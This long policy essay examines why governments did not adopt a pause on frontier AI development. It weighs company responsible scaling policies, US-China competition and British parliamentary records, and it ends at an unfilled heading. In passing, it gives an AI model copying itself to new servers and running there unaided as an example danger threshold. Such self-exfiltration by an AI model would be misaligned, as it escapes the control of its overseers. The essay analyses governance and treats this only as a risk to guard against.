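# Why governments passed over an AI pause: explanations that compete with the influence of responsible scaling policies

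## What a pause would be, and what counts as neglecting it

An AI pause is a halt, for a set time or until some condition is met, to the development of AI systems above some level of capability or computing power. Campaigners, researchers and some legislators have asked governments for one since March 2023. By December 2026 no national government had adopted one. Some critics blame the safety policies that AI companies wrote for themselves. They argue that these policies, which let development continue under conditions, gave ministers something more comfortable to endorse. Others point to rivalry between the United States and China, hopes for economic growth, industry lobbying, doubts about enforcement, or disbelief in the danger. Testing these explanations against one another requires first settling what governments passed over and what counts as passing it over.

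### The systems a pause would stop

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), contrasts these multi-purpose models with conventional tools that perform one task. The models that count as frontier change quickly. GPT-4 was at the frontier when OpenAI released it in March 2023 and is far behind it now, so anyone who wants to halt frontier AI needs a definition that stays fixed long enough to enforce.

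The usual candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A regulator can calculate it before a training run starts from the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the planned running time. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are similar, though OpenAI never published the figure.

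A compute cap loosens over time because developers learn to get more out of each operation. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu once estimated that in computer vision the compute required for a given performance halves about every nine months. At that rate, the requirement would halve four times in three years, so a model just under an unchanged cap would match one that had needed sixteen times as much compute when the cap was set. The alternative is to limit capability. Many recent proposals set the limit at superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence across all domains. A capability limit tracks the danger more directly, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists.

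### Kinds of pause

The best-known proposal for a fixed-term pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The letter, which more than 30,000 people eventually signed, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable, it said, and include "all key actors". Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, subject to independent audit, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on making existing systems more accurate and transparent could continue.

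The signatories first asked companies to pause. They wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium", a pause imposed by law or by an agreement between states, only if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. They asked for "at least" six months but set no maximum, and they did not define "more powerful than GPT-4" by compute or test scores. A ministry that wanted to assess the proposal in April 2023 would first have had to settle these terms itself.

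Under a conditional pause, development halts when a model crosses a danger threshold that regulators set in advance, such as being able to complete most of the steps in copying itself to new servers and running there unaided. Development resumes once the developer shows that the risk is under control. Supporters like this design because nobody has to give anything up on the day the rule passes and safety researchers can study stronger models before the halt. Opponents reply that companies can manipulate the tests for the threshold, and that the tests may miss the moment when a model becomes dangerous.

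Conditions can also apply to other parts of a pause. In a 2025 statement with some 134,000 signatories, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence that would need no trigger and would be lifted only with broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit, according to Lord Hunt of Kings Heath in a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 2026).

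Few governments would set out to impose an indefinite pause, meaning one with no end date, but some temporary halts end and others become permanent. American officials stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments, which can make pathogens more dangerous, in 2014 and resumed in 2017. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident of 2011 turned into a complete phase-out. An AI pause could also become permanent if lifting it required a proof of safety that nobody knows how to supply. Chips and training methods would also accumulate during a long halt and make the restart more abrupt, giving governments another reason to delay it. So an official may reject a six-month pause because they expect it to become indefinite.

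Pauses also differ in whom they bind. A national pause binds developers in one country. A British pause would achieve little because, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out, firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models, outside the reach of British law. A pause by the United States alone would stop far more, at least until developers elsewhere caught up. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in Britain and the United States have introduced bills to ban superintelligent AI. The American bill, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed, would halt work on advanced AI and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). An international pause needs both agreement among the states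 that host frontier developers and verification, the means by which each party checks that the others are complying.

### The summits and the company policies

Governments have had four large occasions to discuss such an agreement, and none produced one. Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on AI safety. Developers also agreed to submit new models to Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests them, according to a statement carried by Wired-Gov from Greg Clark, who then chaired the Commons science committee. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. At France's AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, sixty countries signed the declaration but Britain did not, Lord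 Clement-Jones told the Lords (Hansard). India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

The company frameworks of the Seoul summit were modeled on responsible scaling policies. A responsible scaling policy is a company's published commitment to add safeguards as its models reach set danger thresholds, and to hold back if the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and other leading developers followed with similar frameworks. Such a policy resembles a conditional pause, except that the company sets the thresholds, judges whether its models have crossed them, and can rewrite the policy. The scaling-policy explanation is the claim that governments neglected a pause because these policies gave them an acceptable substitute.

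### Four ways of not adopting a pause

A government neglected a pause if it never studied the idea, and outsiders then have to infer why from what officials did and wrote about other things. A government that studied a pause and rejected it did not neglect it, and it left reasons that others can read and dispute, even if some are pretexts. All four cases below end without a pause, and all but the last count as neglect.

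| Case | What a reader finds in official papers | Neglect? |
|---|---|---|
| Never mentioned | No reference to a pause, and no trace of anyone putting the idea to the body concerned | Yes |
| Kept off the agenda | Someone put the idea to the body, which left it out of its plans, its meetings or its answer | Yes |
| Dismissed without assessment | The body names the idea and turns it down, with no analysis or with a bare reason | Yes |
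| Assessed then rejected | The body describes a version of the pause, weighs its effects and feasibility, and decides against it | No |

Official papers include white papers, strategies, impact assessments, summit declarations, ministerial answers and committee reports. The absence of a pause from these papers is informative only if their writers had reason to know of the idea. Any government with an AI policy had reason to know of it because of the 2023 letter.

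An agenda can also omit a pause without anyone having removed it. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that the British government's introduction to the Bletchley summit defined AI safety as the "prevention and mitigation of harms" from AI. A halt to development would fit that definition, but so would a programme of model testing that doesn't include discussion of a halt. To show that officials kept a pause off an agenda, a researcher therefore needs evidence that someone proposed it for that agenda, not just its absence under a broad heading.

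The distinction between dismissing a pause and assessing it is the most open to dispute. A workable rule is that officials have assessed a pause if they specify which pause they mean (who stops, above what threshold, for how long), argue from some evidence about what would follow, and compare the result with at least one other option. They could do this in a single page. A stricter rule, such as requiring a full impact assessment, would count nearly every proposal as neglected, because governments turn down most proposals in a sentence. It also helps to compare how the same officials treated related proposals. If a white paper has several pages on licensing AI developers and one line on pausing them, the difference needs explaining. If each proposal gets one line, officials still dismissed the pause without assessing it, but they treated it as they treat most proposals, so there need not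 be a special reason.

Civil servants may have analysed a pause in advice that ministers never released. Readers of the public record would then mistake a considered rejection for neglect, though a single released memo could show otherwise.

### Hard examples

Britain's record for 2026 is a test case for each of these boundaries. On 29 January Lord Hunt asked the government what plans it had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, and Hansard shows that the peers who spoke weighed the idea. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States under President Trump would be more likely to obstruct it than to help. Lord Tarassenko, after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, judged it unenforceable. Lord Strasburger agreed that enforcement would be hard but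 called a moratorium "our only hope".

Lord Markham made the fullest case against a moratorium. He argued that North Korea got nuclear weapons even though building them takes massive infrastructure that other countries can observe, and that superintelligent AI takes less and is easier to hide. He concluded that a "one-sided moratorium" would restrict Britain while worse actors carried on, but Lord Hunt had asked about an international one. The difficulty of detection is relevant to both kinds, while the concern about restricting Britain applies only to a pause that others do not join.

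Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government. She described the work of existing regulators and of the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models, then turned to data centres, start-up investment and skills, and argued that being a global leader in developing and deploying AI would keep the country safest. She neither mentioned a moratorium nor refused one. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, read the strategy as a way to dismiss the call. It is more accurate to say that she kept the idea off the agenda, but either way the executive neglected the proposal. The peers' arguments do not count as a government assessment of it. Neither does the answer in Lords questions three days earlier, in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), that people still debate how to define superintelligence and whether it is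 achievable, because that is only one premise of a possible argument against a pause.

In September the government went further and rejected a specific proposal. Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Because the reply came with no analysis, it counts as dismissal without assessment. It is also ambiguous. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the bill combined a domestic ban with a duty on the government to seek a global one, and a minister could think a British statute the wrong instrument while favouring a treaty. Published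 reasoning would show whether the government objected only to the statute or to a treaty as well, and if that reasoning met the rule above, the case would no longer count as neglect.

The government's opposition to Sobel's bill is weaker evidence than it seems. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law, and bills introduced this way rarely pass, whatever their subject. But because of the bill and the letter, no British minister could plausibly say after September 2026 that nobody had raised the matter.

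A parliamentary committee's call for a power to stop AI systems does not show that the government has stopped neglecting a pause. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a report on 18 November 2026 that listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, with recommendations on each. One gap is the lack of powers "to restrict or halt deployment". Deployment means putting a model into use, so a developer ordered to halt it could still train the next model, and the order would not be a pause in the sense of the 2023 letter. A separate gap, on controls over training and over the use of models inside the company before release, comes closer. Even a recommendation for a full pause would show only that one Commons committee had taken the idea seriously. Ministers do not have to follow a committee's recommendations, but by convention they must reply, normally within two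 months. A reply that examined a power to halt training and rejected it with reasons would count as assessment.

### Why the answer varies

Whether Britain neglected a pause in 2026 therefore has no single answer, so the sensible unit to classify is one branch of one government in one period. The Lords debated a pause in January, the executive passed over it that month and refused a version of it in September, and a Commons committee took up related powers in November. On 30 November Burnham told another committee that nations must rally behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That principle falls short of a pause, though it could become the ground for one.

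A government's silence about a pause is stronger evidence of neglect in some countries than in others. A state with no frontier developer has nothing at home to halt, so if its strategy omits a national pause, there is little to explain. Its silence about an international pause is more telling, since it can still vote at the United Nations and sign declarations. Silence about a national pause is much stronger evidence in the United States, where the government could stop many of the leading developers by law.

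These differences leave room for several causes. Lobbying might keep a bill from a vote in one legislature, while a finance ministry's growth targets decide the matter in another country. But the cases are not independent. Baroness Neville-Jones gave up on a moratorium because of the American position, and if other governments reasoned as she did, whatever influenced the US government also influenced them indirectly. A researcher who counted each of those governments as separate support for one cause would be counting the same evidence many times.

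The Future of Life Institute published its letter in March 2023, and Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy that September. A government that passed over a pause in the six months between cannot have done so because a published scaling policy satisfied it. Some other cause must explain those months, even if scaling policies explain the years that followed.

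## The explanation that the others compete with: responsible scaling policies as a substitute

According to the scaling-policy explanation, events from September 2023 onward followed four steps. First, companies and evaluators offered a middle way between a moratorium and doing nothing. Second, officials adopted its vocabulary. Third, debate moved from whether companies should build stronger models to how they should build them. Fourth, a pause came to look redundant or extreme, so officials never examined it. The explanation needs all four steps, so someone who gives each a 70% chance, assuming that the earlier ones happened, should give all four together only about a 24% chance (0.7^4 ≈ 0.24).

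### What each step requires

ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR, developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy. In September 2023, its *Responsible scaling practices* recommended such policies as a "pragmatic middle ground" between people who want moratoriums and people who think it too early to worry. The group changed the wording on 26 October, six days before the Bletchley summit. The edited version, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), replaces the reference to a middle ground with the heading "Broad appeal" and adds that the group designed the policies for companies and does not intend them as a substitute for regulation. According to a footnote, the group made the edit because readers had worried that it seemed to be offering conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate global one. Its staff therefore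 knew within a month of the danger that the policies would substitute for a pause.

Officials did pick up the vocabulary of responsible scaling. METR cites a speech on the subject by Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, from October 2023, lists "responsible capability scaling" first among nine practices. But for the explanation to hold, officials must also have accepted that thresholds companies set for themselves are an adequate answer to dangerous models. Their use of the vocabulary doesn't establish this, because a ministry could ask companies for their scaling policies while also studying licences or a pause.

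Responsible scaling policies could have shifted the debate from whether to continue AI development to how to continue it only if officials had been considering a halt, or were about to. The best evidence of such a shift would be a government paper from before September 2023 that treats a halt as an option, followed by a later paper from the same office that replaces it with company thresholds.

Evidence that officials thought a pause redundant would differ from evidence that they thought it extreme. Officials who think a pause redundant will point to the companies' commitments when someone proposes one. Those who think it extreme will call it radical or unrealistic, but people called the 2023 letter that before any scaling policy existed, so the description alone is weak evidence of the cause. In either case, the explanation also requires that officials would have examined a pause if the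 policies had not existed, when they might instead have done nothing.

### The critics

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, objected that scaling policies treated scaling as the default. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), he wrote that "there is no responsible scaling of frontier AI systems right now". He would have worried less if developers had promised to scale only if they really needed to, and had listed the signs of that need. The most careful developers gave vague conditions for stopping, which he still welcomed as a first step toward not advancing at all.

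Soares thought the British government's request for companies' safety policies was useful, but much less important than other measures. He wanted compute thresholds, central monitoring of chips, an indefinite halt to the development of better chips, and panels of independent actuaries to estimate each laboratory's risk. He also wanted a plan for when companies say they cannot proceed safely and smaller groups are close behind. He had seen no sign that the government kept a list of such measures. His complaint supports the claim that officials neglected stronger options, but he did not argue that the company policies were the reason for this neglect.

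Siméon Campos did make a causal argument, in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023). He objected that the name "responsible scaling" implies that not scaling is not an option, and that the policies put no numbers on risk. For example, Anthropic had called it "unlikely" that a certain class of model could survive on its own outside the company, without saying whether that meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Without such numbers, officials cannot tell a strong policy from a weak one. Campos expected companies to push the weak version by arguing that a pause was unrealistic and would harm innovation or the country's position in an international race. He expected officials to accept it because it seemed to promise "no trade-off between capabilities and safety".

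This is a real mechanism, and Campos described it before most of the events. But it relies on arguments about innovation and international competition, and ministers who found those arguments convincing would have turned a pause down even if nobody had written a scaling policy.

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe reported the effect in an October 2023 essay, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. When they discussed moratoriums with politicians, investors and members of the AI safety community, they wrote, people told them many times that they were in a minority and that there was an acceptable way to continue scaling. They accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of using his company's policy to make a moratorium look like the extreme version of an extreme position, and said that developers' representatives used the same argument against them.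 They also blamed safety researchers who privately wanted a halt but publicly endorsed scaling policies.

Their account is the closest thing to direct testimony that a pause lost ground because of the policies. It is hard to use as evidence because they named no official, ministry or meeting, and they were campaigning for a halt. One reader replied that advocating a second-best policy is not dishonest, just as a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15. Another suspected that many researchers kept quiet about a halt because they did not believe in one.

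### The defenders

Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who helped to draft its policy, denied that people had to choose between a pause and scaling policies. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), he argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to put that condition into scaling policies. Someone with no such condition wants a stop, which he considered unrealistic for the time being. He thought the best route even to a stop was a scaling policy with thresholds that nobody could meet. From the start, his plan was for companies to commit first and for governments to then turn the commitments into law. He argued that a government finds it easy to act when 80% of an industry has accepted a standard and the other 20% is pressing ahead without it. He also expected companies to agree more readily to give up future profits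 than present ones.

Hubinger added that governments did not know how to respond to calls for a pause because campaigners were not asking for any particular policy. If he was right, the vagueness of those calls is another competing explanation, and the undefined terms in the 2023 letter give it some support.

Paul Christiano, who contributed much of the design of scaling policies, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that he expected them to make effective regulation more likely, and that he would have "significant reservations" if he thought the opposite. He agreed that a lasting, global and well-enforced pause that also covered hardware would reduce risk further, but he did not want it to be the only option because he thought it would be costly and hard to achieve. He estimated that very good scaling policies, backed by international regulation, could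 cut the risk about tenfold, and conceded that "responsible" might be the wrong word if the remaining chance of extinction was 1%. He had mostly seen people discuss voluntary policies in settings where the likely alternative was less action. If he judged those settings correctly, the policies replaced inaction rather than a pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who was then at the funder Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him. He supported scaling policies as a compromise with people who doubted the danger, because many more people could agree to pause under certain conditions than to pause at once. He conceded that governments might, as critics feared, treat the policies as sufficient and either refrain from regulating or write them into law. But he argued that if the public wants stricter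 rules than companies accept, governments will treat the industry's standards as a minimum, and that if it doesn't, a standard that includes conditional pauses is a gain.

Karnofsky's answer works only if the policies leave public and official demand for stricter rules unchanged. The critics claim that the policies reduce it. Hubinger identified the same disagreement in his reply to simeon_c. He agreed that the existing policies were insufficient and said the crux was whether enacting them would make better rules easier or harder to get later. He expected AI's growing economic impact to open many more opportunities for legislation, while Campos thought governments would have too little time to revise a bad first attempt.

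The defenders' denials also don't rule out this explanation. Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, told the governments at Bletchley that scaling policies were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". But a prototype for rules on testing and auditing can still take the place of a pause. The explanation also concerns what officials concluded, and they could have seen the policies as a substitute for a pause even if those who wrote the policies didn't want them to.

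### The Seoul promise

In May 2024, governments publicly endorsed the principle that companies should leave some models unbuilt, which fits poorly with the critics' claim that the debate had moved on from whether to build stronger models. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, promised that in the extreme they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The UK government repeated the promise in its press release. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed at Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds for the development and deployment of frontier AI.

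The promise weakens the argument that scaling policies made a halt seem extreme and strengthens the argument that they made one seem redundant. An official who read it could conclude that a pause was already arranged and would begin when needed. But the sixteen companies had made separate promises with no common trigger, so one could stop while the other fifteen continued. As with the earlier scaling policies, each company would set and apply its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate".

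Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* contains slight evidence that officials found the promises sufficient. The magazine asked Britain's technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether it thought the voluntary ones were enough. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". An official who accepted the voluntary commitments as a substitute would answer this way, but the question was about binding rules in general, and a press office would probably defend a new agreement whatever ministers thought of it.

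### Anthropic withdraws its commitment

The defenders' difficulty began on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic changed its policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says that the company cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and the others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors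 are blazing ahead".

Anthropic kept a commitment to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, but Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. Neither situation covers a close race against careless rivals, which is when people most want a pause.

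A campaigner who had followed Hubinger's advice and put a resumption condition into Anthropic's policy would have lost the pause when Anthropic's board decided to drop it. METR had allowed for this in 2023, when it suggested that developers could reserve the right to continue if other companies' scaling posed an unacceptable risk. Campos called this the "white knight clause" and said it killed the commitment. Hubinger could reply that he had always wanted governments to make the policies compulsory. But by the start of 2025, a reviewer of *RSPs are pauses done right* saw no likely path to good policies at 80% of companies, or to durable regulation to enforce them. The reviewer thought scaling policies might be pauses done right if regulation imposed them, but not while they were voluntary.

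Governments did act on part of the plan. Anthropic (2026) says the principles behind scaling policies helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, which require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, also describes the company frameworks as a foundation for those laws. Hubinger can count the laws as the second stage of his plan, while Campos can count them as the weak version he warned about. Which of them is right depends on what the same legislators would have passed without a company model to copy, and the text of the laws doesn't show that.

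Anthropic instead attributes the lack of stronger action to governments' turn toward competitiveness and economic growth, and to the ambiguity of its own thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because stronger models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic has an interest in blaming politics and test methods, but admitting that the tests were inconclusive also counts against it, because its old policy depended on them. The ambiguity also suggests another way scaling policies could have delayed a pause. If officials had agreed to act once a model crossed a threshold, and nobody could tell whether one had, they would have kept waiting without ever deciding that a pause was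 unnecessary.

If officials did not consider a pause because companies promised to stop when necessary, they had reason to reconsider once the first company to make that promise withdrew it. The British government refused Alex Sobel's bill seven months later. Ministers may still have relied on other companies' policies, or may not have noticed the change. If neither is true, something other than the promise kept them from considering a pause.

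### Experiments on mild and strong measures

Researchers have directly tested whether a mild measure can reduce support for a strong one, though not for AI. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation*, a 2017 working paper later published in the *American Political Science Review*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, all groups that often demand environmental rules. They told participants about companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured the effect on demand for government regulation. The experiments covered six environmental issues, according to Dana and Nadler's *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019). Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter regulation, but only when nearly all the companies in an industry took part. In a 2019 article for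 Stanford's business school, Malhotra suggested that firms may exceed legal requirements to reduce demand for stricter regulation.

*The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein, examines a weak government measure rather than a corporate one. The research began from a dispute over whether anyone really treats nudges as substitutes for stronger policies. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without forbidding or taxing anything. The one in this research enrolled households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. Mother Jones' *Support for Climate Change Policies Is a Mile Wide and an Inch Deep* (2019) reports that 70% of respondents supported a carbon tax before they heard of the nudge, and 53% did afterward. A second round gave similar results. Six studies in all found such a drop in support, one of them with people involved in policymaking.

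The three researchers think that nudges offer false hope of solving a problem without considerable cost. Two further results support this explanation. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the nudge no longer reduced support for the carbon tax when respondents learned how small the nudge's effect would be, or when they learned that revenue from the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes. Respondents who learned of the small effect supported the nudge as much as before.

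### From carbon taxes to a pause

The experiments make substitution plausible for AI and show that it can affect officials too. False hope of a cheap solution is also very close to what Campos predicted. But the result of each study depends on a condition, and it is doubtful that either condition held for AI.

Malhotra and his colleagues found an effect only with near-universal participation. In September 2023 one company had a scaling policy. Sixteen had promised one by the end of May 2024, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists only ten of them as having published one by December 2025. Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai were among the other six. If participation matters for AI as it did for environmental programmes, substitution should have been weak at the time of Bletchley and strongest after Seoul. A government that passed over a pause as readily in autumn 2023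 as it did after Seoul probably had another reason.

Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found that telling people about the mild measure's limits removed the effect. Officials had access to similar warnings from Soares and Campos, and to a weaker one from Amodei at Bletchley. But respondents in the carbon-tax study learned how little the nudge would do, whereas officials heard conflicting estimates of what scaling policies would achieve. A policy that is no substitute for regulation may still achieve a lot, and Christiano thought that very good scaling policies could.

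Scaling policies also differ from nudges because they include a conditional version of the pause they might displace, whereas a renewable energy plan does not include a small carbon tax. A scaling policy could therefore make a pause more familiar and easier to propose, as Karnofsky hoped. Neither set of experiments tested for this effect.

The largest gap is in the starting level of support. Most respondents favoured the carbon tax before they heard about the nudge, and support then fell from 70% to 53%, a loss of about a quarter. If a government had a 4% chance of adopting a pause in 2023, the same proportional loss would have reduced it to 3%, and scaling policies would explain almost none of the outcome. They could explain more of the neglect, because a government may be quite likely to study a proposal it is very unlikely to adopt. How likely any government was to study a pause in 2023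 depends on the other obstacles, beginning with the fear that a rival country would continue developing AI.

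## Competition between the United States and China

Fear of competition from China predates both the scaling policies and the 2023 letter. American officials restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, five months before the letter. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, described the AI race with China as a talking point that had grown into an institutional stance. Competition could therefore have kept governments from considering a pause between March and September 2023, before any scaling policies existed.

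The competition argument against a pause has four premises:

1. The country that leads in AI gains a decisive advantage over the others.
2. China would not stop if the United States did.
3. A pause by the United States alone would therefore cost it the lead.
4. The two countries cannot agree on a joint pause.

The argument that competition rules out every kind of pause depends on all four claims, but people seldom defend them all. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that people usually argue about whether to race and take the rest for granted.

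### The advantage of leading

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the military advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons. For him to be right, according to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), military capability would have to jump, because other states could keep up with a gradual rise by building their own systems. The leader would also have to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, for example by finding the submarines and mobile launchers they would use to strike back. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence that tried this, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Other analysts expect spies to copy the leader's systems before the advantage is worth much.

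A weaker version is that the leader sells more, sets technical standards and has better weapons. Katzke and Futerman described this wish for a general technological advantage as the dominant view in American politics at the end of 2024. This version is easier to believe but is a weaker reason to refuse a pause. A country can recover from a temporary setback in an ordinary technology, and much of the benefit depends on how widely its companies and armed forces use AI rather than on who trains the best model. Calling the competition a "race" obscures the difference between the two versions because the word suggests a finish line with a winner and a loser, as a Lowy Institute commentary points out.

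### What China wants from AI

In 2017, China's State Council set a goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) reports that China had spent the year closing the gap with American laboratories, building a rival governance body and betting on open-source models.

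The Chinese government's plans are more modest. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive strategy for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Its main purpose is to spread AI applications through industry to help the economy and offset demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a state-led AGI project would require. Private spending is also lower. Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Douthat (2026), in *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, that the two countries' goals differ so much that their competition is hard to call a race. Rendall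 and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

The competition argument assumes that China would not stop, which could be true even if China is not racing. A government that wants AI for factories and hospitals would lose little by accepting a limit on superintelligence, but it might also suspect that the United States was trying to keep Chinese companies in second place. China's published plans don't show which reaction is more likely, because they were not written with an American pause in mind.

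### The cost of pausing alone

How much a pause would harm the United States' competitive position depends on the size of its lead. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the leading American models by an average of seven months since 2023. If Chinese developers kept their previous pace, a six-month American pause would cut that lead to one month, and a year-long pause would put American developers five months behind.

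The calculation probably overstates the loss. Chinese developers learn from American models and publications, so an American pause might slow them too. The United States could also keep its chip controls during a pause. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that Chinese companies would not catch up soon even with many more chips, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi's Mic Works*. If he is right, the United States could pause briefly, though not indefinitely, without losing its lead.

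Staying ahead is also risky. If superintelligence would bring dominance, China would have reason to sabotage or attack American data centers before the United States finished building it. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this only if China didn't understand the stakes, the project stayed secret, or China believed it could still win. They think secrecy is probably impossible at the necessary scale. And China would believe it could win only if the race were close, in which case the United States couldn't be sure of winning.

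A country that pauses alone risks falling behind, but if the United States and China paused for the same period, the United States would keep roughly the lead it had. The 2023 letter and Demis Hassabis both had a joint pause in mind. The fear of falling behind is an objection to such a pause only if the two countries cannot agree on it.

### The chances of a joint pause

Several observers have doubted that the United States and China would agree to restrain AI. In June, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the two countries. In September, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked both governments to slow the technology, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that experts expected no such agreement. The newsletter *FP! Week In Review #41* called a proposed deal to delay superintelligence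 until 2040 an absurd premise.

China's approach to nuclear weapons gives some support to this view. Beijing declines to discuss limits until the United States and Russia reduce their much larger stockpiles, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Golden Dome and a New Kind of Nuclear Arms Race*. A country that is behind in AI has a similar reason to refuse a freeze. It can also tell the leading country to solve its own problem. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) imagined Xi Jinping answering an American request to slow down by telling Trump to do something about it himself if he was worried about losing control of his AI.

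China has cooperated on safety in smaller ways. It signed the Bletchley declaration, and at the Paris summit in February 2025 it presented an AI Safety and Development Institute, a network of organizations that test models. Paul Triolo, who attended the closed meeting where China presented the institute, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that American efforts to slow China have blocked progress toward an international safety regime. If he is right, American policy is partly responsible for the unwillingness to cooperate that some American officials attribute to China.

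The absence of an agreement is also only weak evidence that none is possible. If governments never seriously proposed a joint pause, there would be no agreement whether or not China was willing, and their failure to propose one would still need explaining. The difficulty of verifying compliance is a more serious obstacle because it would remain even if both governments wanted a pause.

### What American officials wrote and said in 2025

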